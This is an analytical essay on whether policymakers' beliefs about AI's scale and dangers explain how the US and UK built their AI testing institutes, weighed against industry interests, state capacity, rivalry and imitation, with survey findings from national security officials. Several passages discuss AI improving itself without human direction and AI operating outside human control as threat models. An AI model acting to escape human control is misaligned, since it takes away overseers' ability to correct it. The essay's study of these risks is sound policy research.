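# How Policymakers' Beliefs About AI's Scale and Risks Shape National Institutions

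## Beliefs, strategies and institutions: the terms of the question

Governments have made policy for artificial intelligence (AI) for about a decade and have organised for it in very different ways. Some run offices that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Others have concentrated on investment and computing power, or have published plans and built little. Politicians and officials also disagree about how much of the economy AI will change, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and what will happen to jobs. Those beliefs could explain the differences between institutions, but so could industry interests, existing state structures, imitation and rivalry between countries.

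The United States and the United Kingdom differed sharply in the second half of 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The stated aim was to reflect the "limitless opportunities" that the technology creates for Americans (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The federal office that tests advanced models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office serves as "industry's primary point of contact" in government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"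 by foreign governments.

Two months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records his warning that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain's counterpart to CAISSI, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

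Both leaders inherited their testing offices from predecessors who set them up in November 2023, so neither built an office to suit his beliefs. Burnham moved the British one to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but that was four months before the warning, and the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists growth, prosperity and better public services as the reasons, not the danger of AI. CAISSI's mandate also doesn't fit a government that sees no danger at all, since its staff evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

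### What counts as a belief

A policymaker's belief is what a minister, legislator or official takes to be true about AI, as far as statements, surveys or decisions reveal it. Policymakers in one country can hold many different beliefs. In one week of December 2026, Trump praised the "super" in super intelligence, while Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause the most advanced work. "The government believes" can therefore only be shorthand for what the people with the power to decide believe.

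Nobody can observe a politician's private beliefs, and politicians choose their public statements for an audience. The British case is unusually well documented because Burnham read out part of the advice behind the warning. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript with a passage from the AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister. The institute's staff wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development, but added, "How far this goes is highly uncertain". They were referring to the possibility that Burnham stressed, that AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. The press statement kept the "tipping point" but left out most of the uncertainty. Burnham may be more convinced than his advisers, or he may just as easily have wanted other leaders to listen because he was about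 to chair the G20, the forum of the largest economies.

Spending and law require more commitment than speech, so they are usually better evidence of what policymakers believe, and they can differ from the rhetoric. When Trump signed an order on AI security in June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credited him with eliminating the previous administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The order, published in the Federal Register (2026), commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector". But it also gives officials a task that would make little sense if the technology were harmless. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury are to develop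 a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models. Developers take part voluntarily.

Decisions can also be consistent with more than one belief. The British Budget of 2026 put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office gave one figure for all of it. Both someone who fears loss of human control and someone who fears only hackers would spend money that way. Burnham announced the sum alongside the response to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

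Inferring beliefs from decisions can also make an explanation circular. If we conclude that a government fears catastrophe because it has a safety institute, we cannot then use that fear to explain the institute. Explaining an institution by beliefs requires separate evidence of those beliefs, such as a survey or a statement that came before the institution.

### Scale, catastrophe and jobs

The beliefs that matter most for institutions concern different things, and it helps to keep them separate.

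- **Perceived scale** is how large a change a government expects from AI, from one useful technology among many to a transformation of the whole economy and state.
- **Catastrophic risk** is the chance that AI causes mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. A policymaker can think that chance negligible, small but worth preparing for, or high.
- **Labour effects** are what AI does to the number of jobs, their pay and their content.

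The American and British governments describe AI's scale in similar terms. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump wrote that many people consider AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it "likely the most significant technology" in human history, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. A disagreement about scale therefore seems unlikely to explain any differences between their institutions.

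They differ on danger, at least in public. Among large governments, the Trump administration comes closest to believing that AI will bring vast economic gain and little danger. It is an imperfect example, given the June order and CAISSI's tests, and in early December Trump himself conceded that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful". Still, the administration talks to the public mostly about opportunity and only a little about danger.

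Burnham's statement makes the opposite separation, treating loss of control as an urgent danger without mentioning mass unemployment. Its only remark about work is that AI can help "create good jobs". The omission is weak evidence, and shows at most that Burnham, on the day of the gravest warning, did not count job losses as part of the threat.

These combinations are coherent because the beliefs do not imply one another. A model could help a small group make a biological weapon that kills a great many people, yet leave almost every job unchanged. Cheap, unremarkable software could reduce clerical work across a whole economy without endangering anyone's life. Beliefs about scale and jobs are more closely linked, since a technology that transforms the entire economy would almost certainly affect work, but even then a government may expect new jobs to replace the old ones.

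Officials often express these beliefs through a few technical labels. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and makes further inventions possible, as steam power and electricity did. A minister who describes AI this way expects a large change, though one with precedents. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as newer ones are developed. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

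The American order has made the term "super intelligence" much less informative. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as AI. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, which includes spam filters. Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found that half of the 12 science projects in one Department of Energy announcement still had "AI" in their names. So when American officials write "super intelligence" after September 2026, this is evidence that they are following the order, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether they expect superhuman machines.

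### What counts as an institution

An institution is a lasting public body, or a binding rule, with a mandate. Governments produce many other things in response to AI, some of which superficially resemble institutions.

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out aims and planned measures. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, describes how strategies set the direction for existing bodies, divide the work between companies and the state, and draw attention to certain dangers at the expense of others. But a minister can abandon a strategy simply by no longer mentioning it, whereas abolishing an agency requires moving staff, ending budgets and sometimes repealing a law.

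Temporary task forces are harder to classify, because their members may have more influence than any agency head. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members, and the group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. The announcement gives it no budget or legal powers, and no reason to continue under another president. Burnham's reorganisation created a similar group, an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, to drive the overall strategy on AI. The fact sheet doesn't mention any powers or an end date for it.

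A task force can quickly become a lasting institution. The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute has since been renamed, and it has continued through two changes of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department.

Renaming causes the opposite confusion, because an old office can look new. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Lutnick presented the change as a break with a period in which regulation had held innovators back. Both had a point,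 because the office kept testing models but the Commerce Department also gave it a new duty to oppose foreign regulation.

The change from CAISI to CAISSI in October 2026 looks much less substantial. NIST's current page repeats, almost word for word, the Commerce Department's 2025 description of the office as industry's primary point of contact for testing and collaborative research, but now calls the technology "SI". A renamed office counts as a new institution only if its mandate, powers or resources changed along with its name.

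### How institutions differ

Six features make it possible to compare bodies that go by similar names: location in government, mandate, legal powers, budget, staff and permanence.

Location determines whom the head of a body can reach and which priorities it has to compete with. An office in the Cabinet Office works close to the prime minister but has to adapt when the prime minister changes course, while an office inside a standards agency is several steps away from the president. The mandate is the body's formal task. Two institutes that both "test AI" can have quite different mandates; the American one, for example, includes a duty to resist foreign regulation. Legal powers determine whether a body can compel developers to cooperate or can only ask them to. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, whereas the European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and seek fines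 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Budget and staff show whether a government has given a body the means to do its job. The American institute received $10 million in early 2024, a small sum for the country with most of the leading AI companies. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them. Tran also points out that an official announcement establishes only what a body is supposed to do, and that its work must be evaluated to establish what it does. This distinction applies to all six features, and most of what governments publish about their AI bodies consists of announcements.

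An institution's permanence is easy to overrate. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was a full ministry with its own secretary of state, but it lasted only from 2023 to July 2026, when Burnham's government divided its functions among other departments. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, acknowledged that the department had at first struggled for influence across government, but objected that it had only just recovered from one reorganisation when the next began. The small testing institute inside the department survived intact. For AI policy, it may matter more that a function survives, with its people and expertise, than that its department does.

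### A short chronology

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 30 other countries and regions that had followed by December 2020. Bodies dedicated to the dangers of advanced models came later. Britain and the United States founded their safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit hosted by Britain, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024 governments agreed to form an international network of such institutes. In 2025 some governments began to drop the word "Safety". Britain replaced it with "Security" in its institute's name in February, and the United States removed it from its own in June, although Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November. In 2026 the changes reached the centre of government. Burnham broke up the science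 and technology department in July and moved AI strategy into the Cabinet Office, then added the cabinet committee at the end of November. Trump issued the renaming order in September and appointed the task force in October.

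## How a belief could shape an institution, and what else might explain the result

Having many AI companies might make a country's government both more afraid of AI and better able to fund a testing institute. So even if the most fearful governments had the largest institutes, that would not show that fear led them to create those institutes. Yee (1996), in *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies*, raised this kind of objection to a body of earlier research. Two political scientists had found that changes in American public opinion preceded matching changes in policy, within a year, in 66% of their cases, and had concluded that opinion was an important cause of policy. Yee thought such findings were suggestive but incomplete because they did not explain how people's beliefs lead to government action.

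### Ideas as causes of policy

In 1993 the American political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane described three ways ideas can shape policy. An idea can serve as a road map when officials don't know which action will serve their goals and rely on a belief about cause and effect to choose one. It can be a focal point that helps people agree on one arrangement when several would suit them about equally well. It can also become embedded in an institution, whose rules and staff keep applying it after its first supporters have left. All three can operate even when officials are self-interested. A minister who cares only about the next election still needs a view on whether AI will destroy jobs before polling day, and the evidence may not settle the question by then.

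In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Hall (1993) asked how change occurs in the ideas behind a whole field of policy. Hall called such a set of ideas a policy paradigm, a framework that specifies policymakers' goals, their instruments and the kind of problem they face. Hall distinguished three orders of change and used the example of help for the elderly poor to explain the parts of a policy.

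- **First-order change** alters the setting of an instrument, such as the level of the state pension.
- **Second-order change** replaces the instrument, for example by swapping the pension for another kind of support, but keeps the goal.
- **Third-order change** alters the goals themselves, along with the instruments and settings.

Hall's evidence came from British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. First-order changes were routine in annual budgets. Second-order changes were rarer and usually came from officials. In 1971, for instance, the Bank of England replaced limits on bank lending with a system that relied mainly on interest rates. The Treasury lacked the expertise to examine the scheme properly. The money supply grew by 60% in 1972–73, and the authorities soon went back to quantitative controls.

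The third-order change was the move from Keynesian economics to monetarism. Under Keynesian policy, governments adjust taxes and spending to keep unemployment down. Monetarists gave priority to controlling inflation, which they tried to do through the money supply. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian theory could not easily explain. Forecasts failed, the Treasury lost its near-monopoly of authority, and journalists, brokers and new research institutes joined the debate. Although most British economists remained Keynesian, Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took up monetarism. After winning the 1979 election, they filled the cabinet's economic committees with monetarists and promoted sympathetic civil servants. By 1982 the routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England had changed too.

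This is weaker evidence for the power of ideas than it first appears. Hall grants that monetarism attracted Conservatives partly because it gave them new arguments for measures they had long supported, such as lower public spending. The best evidence that the theory mattered in its own right is a comparison with Edward Heath's government of 1970–74, which was also Conservative and made similar promises. When unemployment rose, Heath reversed course and Thatcher did not. Hall argues that Heath did so because he had no alternative economic theory. But Hall acknowledges that Thatcher had also watched Heath fail, and two cases cannot separate the influence of the theory from that of the lesson.

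Later work has also questioned the three orders. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, compared the distribution of budget changes at three levels of aggregation and found them similar, which suggests that a single process may produce both small and large changes. The categories are still useful for description. Extra money for an existing AI testing institute changes a setting. The secret benchmark that Trump ordered in June 2026 is a new instrument, though the administration's declared goal of faster innovation stayed the same. For a third-order change, a government that had put growth first would have to put human control first instead and accept slower growth. Burnham's speech points in that direction, but £500 million for testing and defence falls far short of accepting slower growth for the sake of control.

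It's also possible that AI policy has no paradigm yet. Hall expected paradigms mainly in technical fields supervised by experts or long-serving administrators, and thought ideas in other fields would be looser and change more often.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that beliefs explain AI institutions combines several smaller claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others.

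1. Governments hold different beliefs about AI's scale, its dangers and its effects on work.
2. The belief that prevails in a government fixes the problem definition, the choice to treat AI as one kind of problem and not another, for example as security and not employment.
3. The problem definition decides which ministry takes charge.
4. That ministry's habits shape the mandate and powers of the new body.
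5. The body outlives the belief.

Governments plainly say different things about AI, but it is unclear whether their beliefs shape institutions beyond what their circumstances already explain. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, points out that political competition selects leaders whose beliefs match the interests of the people who choose them. Members of the US Congress who vote conservatively on social issues probably hold conservative views, but they probably also represent conservative districts, so either could explain their votes. Similarly, a country with a large AI industry will tend to get ministers who believe in AI's promise, and the industry would explain everything that the ministers' beliefs seem to explain.

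However, this selection is loose, because leaders can change while the economy stays much the same. The United States had largely the same AI companies before and after January 2025, yet the new administration removed "Safety" from its testing institute's name within five months. This comparison isn't clean, though, because Trump had different backers from Biden. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, mostly favours another explanation but gives some support to the role of beliefs. It argues that states disagree radically about how important AI will be, and that this leads to different budgets and a different willingness to make trade-offs.

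**From belief to problem definition.** Jacobs's research on pensions shows how officials' definition of a problem can direct their attention. When Germany designed the first public pension scheme in 1889, officials thought of it as a form of insurance. The archives show them reasoning like actuaries about how to build up a fund, but contain no sign that anyone asked whether a future government might misuse it. Within 30 years, political misuse had wiped out the fund. Officials in other countries, who thought of pensions as redistribution, worried a great deal about this risk.

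One belief can support several definitions of the problem. A government that fears an AI catastrophe could treat AI as a matter for the intelligence services, for product regulators or for scientists. It is therefore probably more accurate to say that a belief narrows the definition than that it fixes it. The weaker claim still rules out a good deal, since a government that fears catastrophe is unlikely to treat AI purely as a question of retraining workers.

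**From problem definition to ministry.** Ministries exist to deal with particular kinds of problem, so a security problem should go to a security ministry. But ministries also compete for new subjects, and one may win because it has more staff and better allies. It can then define the problem in its own terms, in which case the choice of ministry shapes the definition. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, describes how established agencies resist unwelcome ideas by manipulating the agenda, withholding information and leaving new agencies out of consultations.

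A determined founder with a clear idea can sometimes overcome this and choose a location to suit it. The US Agency for International Development pressed for control of the Peace Corps, the volunteer programme President Kennedy created in 1961, but Kennedy made it autonomous. Vice President Johnson had warned its first director that the diplomats would "put striped pants on your people". Britain's AI Security Institute, though, seems to have moved to the Cabinet Office without any new definition of the AI problem, if the official reasons for the reorganisation are the real ones. This premise looks like the weakest of the five.

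An agency inside a larger ministry depends on it for staff, money and promotion rules. Drezner calls such agencies embedded, and expects the ministry's culture to wear down their founding ideas. Insulated agencies, such as the Peace Corps, recruit their own people and develop their own culture, so they should survive more often, but they have less influence over the rest of government. An embedded agency that keeps its mission has a better chance of converting its colleagues, so influence can also run from the agency to the ministry.

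A more serious objection is that presidents and legislatures decide an institution's mandate, whatever the habits of the ministry that houses it. The American testing office works through voluntary agreements with companies, as one would expect inside a standards agency. But its duty to oppose foreign regulation looks more like the choice of Trump's commerce secretary. A ministry's habits probably matter most on questions that political leaders leave undecided.

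**Survival.** Goldstein's history of American trade policy, which Jacobs summarises, is the classic example of an idea that lasted because of the institutions built on it. In the late nineteenth century politicians across the spectrum favoured tariffs, and they left most of the power to set them with Congress, whose members had strong reasons to protect producers in their districts. These arrangements sustained protectionism for another 60 years.

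Other bodies are abolished when the leaders who backed them leave office. Bill Clinton's administration dissolved the Council on Competitiveness, a creation of the previous president, on its first day. Drezner notes that an agency can also keep its form but lose some of its founding ideas, which fairly describes the American AI Safety Institute after 2025. The premise that institutions outlive the beliefs behind them therefore describes only a tendency. If they often do, today's institutions partly reflect what earlier governments thought, and a comparison of current beliefs with current institutions could find little connection even if every institution had been created because of policymakers' beliefs.

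Even a good theory of beliefs should leave many institutions unexplained, because any step between a belief and an institution's powers can fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three steps (belief to definition, definition to ministry, and ministry to powers) worked in four out of five cases, independently of the others. All three would work in only about half of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

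### A calculation with invented numbers

Two governments can agree on almost everything and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about one probability. Imagine an agency that costs 100 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. The catastrophe would cost 1 trillion. All these figures are invented. If p is the yearly probability without the agency, the expected loss that the agency prevents each year is

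0.1 × p × 1 trillion = p × 100 billion.

The agency pays for itself only if this amount exceeds its cost of 100 million, so p must be above 0.1 percent.

A government that puts p at 0.5 percent expects the agency to save 500 million a year and builds it, while one that puts p at 0.02 percent expects it to save 20 million and does not. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and it is hard to prove either estimate of p wrong because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

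If the choice is simply whether to have an agency, a third government that believed the risk was 5 percent would build the same one as the government that believed it was 0.5 percent. Whether a government has an agency therefore suggests whether its risk estimate is above the threshold for building one, but not how far it is from that threshold.

Whether officials think the agency is worth its cost depends on how likely they think the catastrophe is, how effective they think the agency would be, and whose losses they count. The last two affect the break-even probability, which is the agency's cost divided by the loss it could prevent if the catastrophe were certain.

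| Invented situation | Loss counted | Cut in probability | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency works alone | 1 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |
| Another country's agency already tests the same models | 1 trillion | 1% | 1% |
| The government counts only its own 5% share of a worldwide loss | 50 billion | 10% | 2% |

The government that believed in a 0.5 percent risk would build an agency only in the first of these situations. If another country already tests the same models, a second agency would find less that is new, and relying on the foreign one may be sensible. In that case, the lack of an agency is not evidence that a government thinks AI is safe. But the foreign agency might withhold its results, ignore dangers specific to the country relying on it, or close after an election.

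The sum also leaves out the costs that testing might impose on companies, and side benefits such as staff who can help against ordinary hackers. It assumes that money can measure the loss, which makes little sense for human extinction, and that the government weighs costs and benefits for the whole country, which politicians may not do. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe during a five-year term is about 0.5 percent. The agency would remove about a tenth of that, so a politician who funded it every year would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a disaster before the next election. A politician who fully accepted the danger could still decide to spend the money on something voters would notice.

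### Four rival explanations

Beliefs are at a disadvantage when researchers compare them with other explanations. Campbell (2002) observed that scholars had paid far less attention to ideas than to self-interest. Jacobs adds that researchers can measure economic conditions fairly well but sincere beliefs only poorly, and random errors in measuring a cause make its effect look smaller than it is. Even so, some of the other explanations below are strong, and several can be true at once.

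#### Industry interests

On this view, governments build the institutions that AI companies want or will tolerate. Wilkinson and colleagues give the most developed recent version, though they write about international agreements. They say international AI governance has failed "not due to a lack of foresight" but because of the political economy of AI. The United States has little reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential models. Companies profit from secrecy and speed, so they resist disclosure. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.

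I doubt that foresight drops out of the story so easily, and Wilkinson and colleagues supply part of the reason.

They say that AI is still a peripheral concern for decision-makers, and that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement remain largely unaware of AI's implications. That sounds much like a lack of foresight. The argument also applies only partly to national bodies, since a government can set up its own testing agency without its rivals' consent.

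Rodrik replies more generally in *When Ideas Trump Interests* that explanations based on interests already contain ideas. What a company wants from a law depends on what it thinks the law will do. A developer that believes a disaster would ruin the whole industry may ask for rules that a less worried competitor opposes.

The most useful evidence would be a binding rule that a government adopted even though the leading companies opposed it in private as well as in public. An institution's design can also be evidence. Jacobs cites a study of Chinese arms control by Alastair Iain Johnston, who asked whether China had adopted new ideas about security or only wanted a better image. China mostly joined agreements that barely limited its military and stayed out of those with substantial constraints, which supported the image explanation. By the same reasoning, a safety institute that relies on companies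 to grant access voluntarily is poor evidence of fear of AI, because it imposes so little on them.

#### State capacity and policy legacy

What a government builds may depend on its state capacity, which is its ability to carry out decisions through staff, money, expertise and legal powers. It may also depend on its policy legacy, the existing programmes and bodies that make some new responses easier than others, since governments usually build on what they already have. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most regulators lack the computing power to evaluate advanced models independently and cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies. A government that is worried about AI but lacks such staff might only publish a strategy.

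The same idea can fare differently in different states, as Keynesian economics did in the United States and Britain. In Margaret Weir's account, which Jacobs summarises, Keynesians entered the American government quickly in the 1930s because political appointees came and went, but that turnover also kept them from gaining a secure position. The British Treasury, staffed by career officials, kept Keynesians out until the Second World War, but once inside they dominated policy for about 30 years.

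Researchers can separate capacity from belief by looking at what governments attempted as well as what they completed. A failed bill, a rejected budget request or a post that the government could not fill suggests that policymakers held the belief but lacked the capacity. A government that had the staff and money but never made a proposal is better evidence that belief mattered. Shocks that reach many countries at once, such as the Depression or the arrival of the AI model Claude Mythos in 2026, also help because researchers can compare how different states responded to roughly the same event.

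#### Rivalry between states

A government may invest in AI, or avoid regulating it, because it fears falling behind another country. Rivalry is hard to separate from belief, since it depends on what each side thinks the other is doing. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* traces the contest between the United States and China to matches of Go, a board game with great cultural prestige in China. In 2016 and 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat two of the world's best players. Two months after the second match, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and American writers were soon describing an AI Cold War.

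Boine notes that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, but American policymakers treated it as a challenge. Their attempts to contain China probably strengthened its wish for self-reliance, so the belief that the two countries were in a race may have helped to create one.

The timing only partly supports this. Two months is a short time to write a national strategy, so the second match is very unlikely to have started the work, and Canada had published its own strategy before the match. Americans also had a material reason to worry about chips, even without a Cold War analogy, because a single company in Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese mainland, made most of the advanced ones.

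If rivalry drives policy, we would expect a government to relax its rules when its rival speeds up and tighten them when the rival slows down, whatever its ministers believe about the dangers. If a government kept burdensome safety rules while its rival sped up, that would be evidence that beliefs shape policy.

#### Imitation

Institutions also spread because governments copy one another. Drezner records that twelve countries announced plans for programmes like the Peace Corps at a conference in Puerto Rico in October 1962. The first AI safety institutes may have served as a similar model, or as a focal point in Goldstein and Keohane's sense. A government that wanted to do something about AI but had no strong view about what to do could set up an institute and join the international network.

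Countries do not automatically copy each other's rules. Wilkinson and colleagues report that other countries have not yet followed the EU's AI Act, although many people expected them to because they had followed earlier European rules, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. They also report that many potential imitators have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States and China.

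If officials copied an institution from another country, it should resemble the original in details that make little sense at home. It should also appear soon after contact with that country, even where officials had shown no earlier concern about the problem. Borrowed wording in national AI strategies would be further evidence of copying. But officials can pick up beliefs as well as designs through contact. British Labour politicians who visited North America in the 1960s returned with a new understanding of racism and a way to legislate against it, according to Erik Bleich's research, which Jacobs also discusses. The decisive question is whether officials held the belief before they chose the institution.

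### Beliefs that justify decisions already made

Each of these rival explanations can account for the speeches as well as the institutions. A government might set up an agency to please an industry or keep up with a neighbour, and then justify it by citing the danger of AI. Yee quotes the political scientist John Odell's observation that politicians often "use science selectively to legitimate policies chosen independently of scientific criteria". People also tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done, so a minister who defends an agency for long enough may sincerely come to believe in the danger. Jacobs warns that interviews and memoirs will then exaggerate the influence of beliefs, even when everyone is telling the truth.

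The order of events can sometimes show whether a belief or something else explains an institution's design. Jacobs found that when Britain designed a new pension scheme in the 1920s, elected ministers proposed building up a fund to pay for it. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund, arguing that politicians could not resist spending the money. Pensions were instead paid out of current taxes, which cost voters less in the short run. Electoral motives are unlikely to explain this result, because the ministers, who had the most to gain from the cheaper option, had argued for the fund.

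Historians could reconstruct this because they had access to the internal papers. Most of the comparable papers on AI are still closed. Researchers can meanwhile follow people who put their views on record before they had any political reason to do so, such as a scientist who published warnings about AI and later joined a government. Jacobs calls them carriers of ideas. If a new body's powers change when such people arrive, and the changes last after the ministers who appointed them have left, belief becomes a more plausible cause. Researchers would still have to rule out that the ministers chose those experts because the experts already agreed with the plan.

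## What policymakers believe about AI, and how it is measured

Surveys offer evidence of policymakers' beliefs independent of their speeches and the institutions they create. The surveys of officials and legislators described here covered only Americans, so they can show how beliefs vary within one country and how they change, but not whether British ministers fear AI more than American officials do.

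### Loss of control, catastrophe and biological weapons

The most detailed recent survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 111 national security professionals gave between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations, through professional networks and to people whom participants suggested, and offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% had worked for the US government or still did.

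The respondents expect AI to have large effects soon. Their median best guess for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive was 2032. The survey defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, although twenty respondents thought this would never happen.

When the institute asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, presented the median as a share of respondents, stating that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The published figures don't support that. About a quarter of respondents gave a probability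 of 75% or more, and at most half gave more than 33%, so between a quarter and a half thought loss of control more likely than not. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control. The figures don't support that either, since at least half of respondents put the probability at 33% or less.

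Respondents were much less pessimistic about mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore think that humans could lose control of AI without millions of people dying. Some may have been thinking of slowly growing dependence on AI, since 39% listed humans gradually ceding agency to it among their top three threats. The press release describes a loss of control "with no way to regain it", but the full report's description of the question omits this condition. The typical respondent thinks a catastrophe quite likely if a lasting loss of control counts as one, but puts the chance at a few percent if only mass death counts.

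The most prominent finding was that 61% placed the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculated this figure by comparing how likely each person thought a catastrophe was with how much risk that person thought society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the risk in a lower range. A person whose two answers fell in the same range could have been slightly above or below their limit, so only the 45%, about 25 people, clearly thought the risk was too high. The report nevertheless states in one place that "most" respondents believe the risk exceeds their own threshold.

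Twenty-five people with relevant expertise answered an optional section on biological weapons. A third of them thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop such weapons, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years, for a total of 70%, or about 17 people. At the launch, one of the expert contributors mistakenly gave the shares as 70% for "already" and 33% for "within two to three years", which add up to an impossible 103% if each person chose one answer. The experts disagreed about how much it matters that AI can help design a pathogen, and several argued that growing, storing and spreading one is harder.

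Other results add up to more than 100% because each respondent could name three top threats. Among respondents, 72% named adversaries' misuse of AI and 51% named automated disinformation.

### Government readiness

Respondents doubted that the government could act on these dangers. Asked to choose the biggest gaps in American defences against AI threats, 59% named speed of response, 48% laws and regulations, and 38% coordination between government and companies. In written answers, many complained that the government had too few technical experts and could not test AI systems independently, so it relied on what companies told it. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." This fits the argument that state capacity limits what governments build, since these people inside the security establishment believe in the danger but say the state lacks the means to deal with it.

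Despite their fears, they did not agree on a policy. Almost nine in ten of them had put the chance of losing control at 10% or more. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

Respondents agreed more about tools. They rated testing and evaluating models the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, with 74% giving it one of the top two scores out of five, and rated international coordination the least effective. AI safety institutes do this testing, so the result is consistent with the idea that fear of catastrophe leads to their creation. But the institutes had existed for more than two years by the time of the survey, and respondents may have favoured an arrangement they already knew.

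Most of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section also wanted rules. Of the 42, 36% chose federal minimum standards combined with rules for each sector, 31% chose standards for each sector alone, and 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The press release added these figures together and reported that 93% favoured "mandatory regulations", though the full report used the word "mandatory" only for the last option.

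Foreign policy experts outside government are similarly pessimistic about institutions. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If these experts are right, governments will build new institutions mainly in response to events, and earlier debate will mostly influence what they choose to build.

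### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two rounds of a survey run with CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local politicians. CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It obtained complete answers from 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI happened to release ChatGPT between the two rounds, in November 2022.

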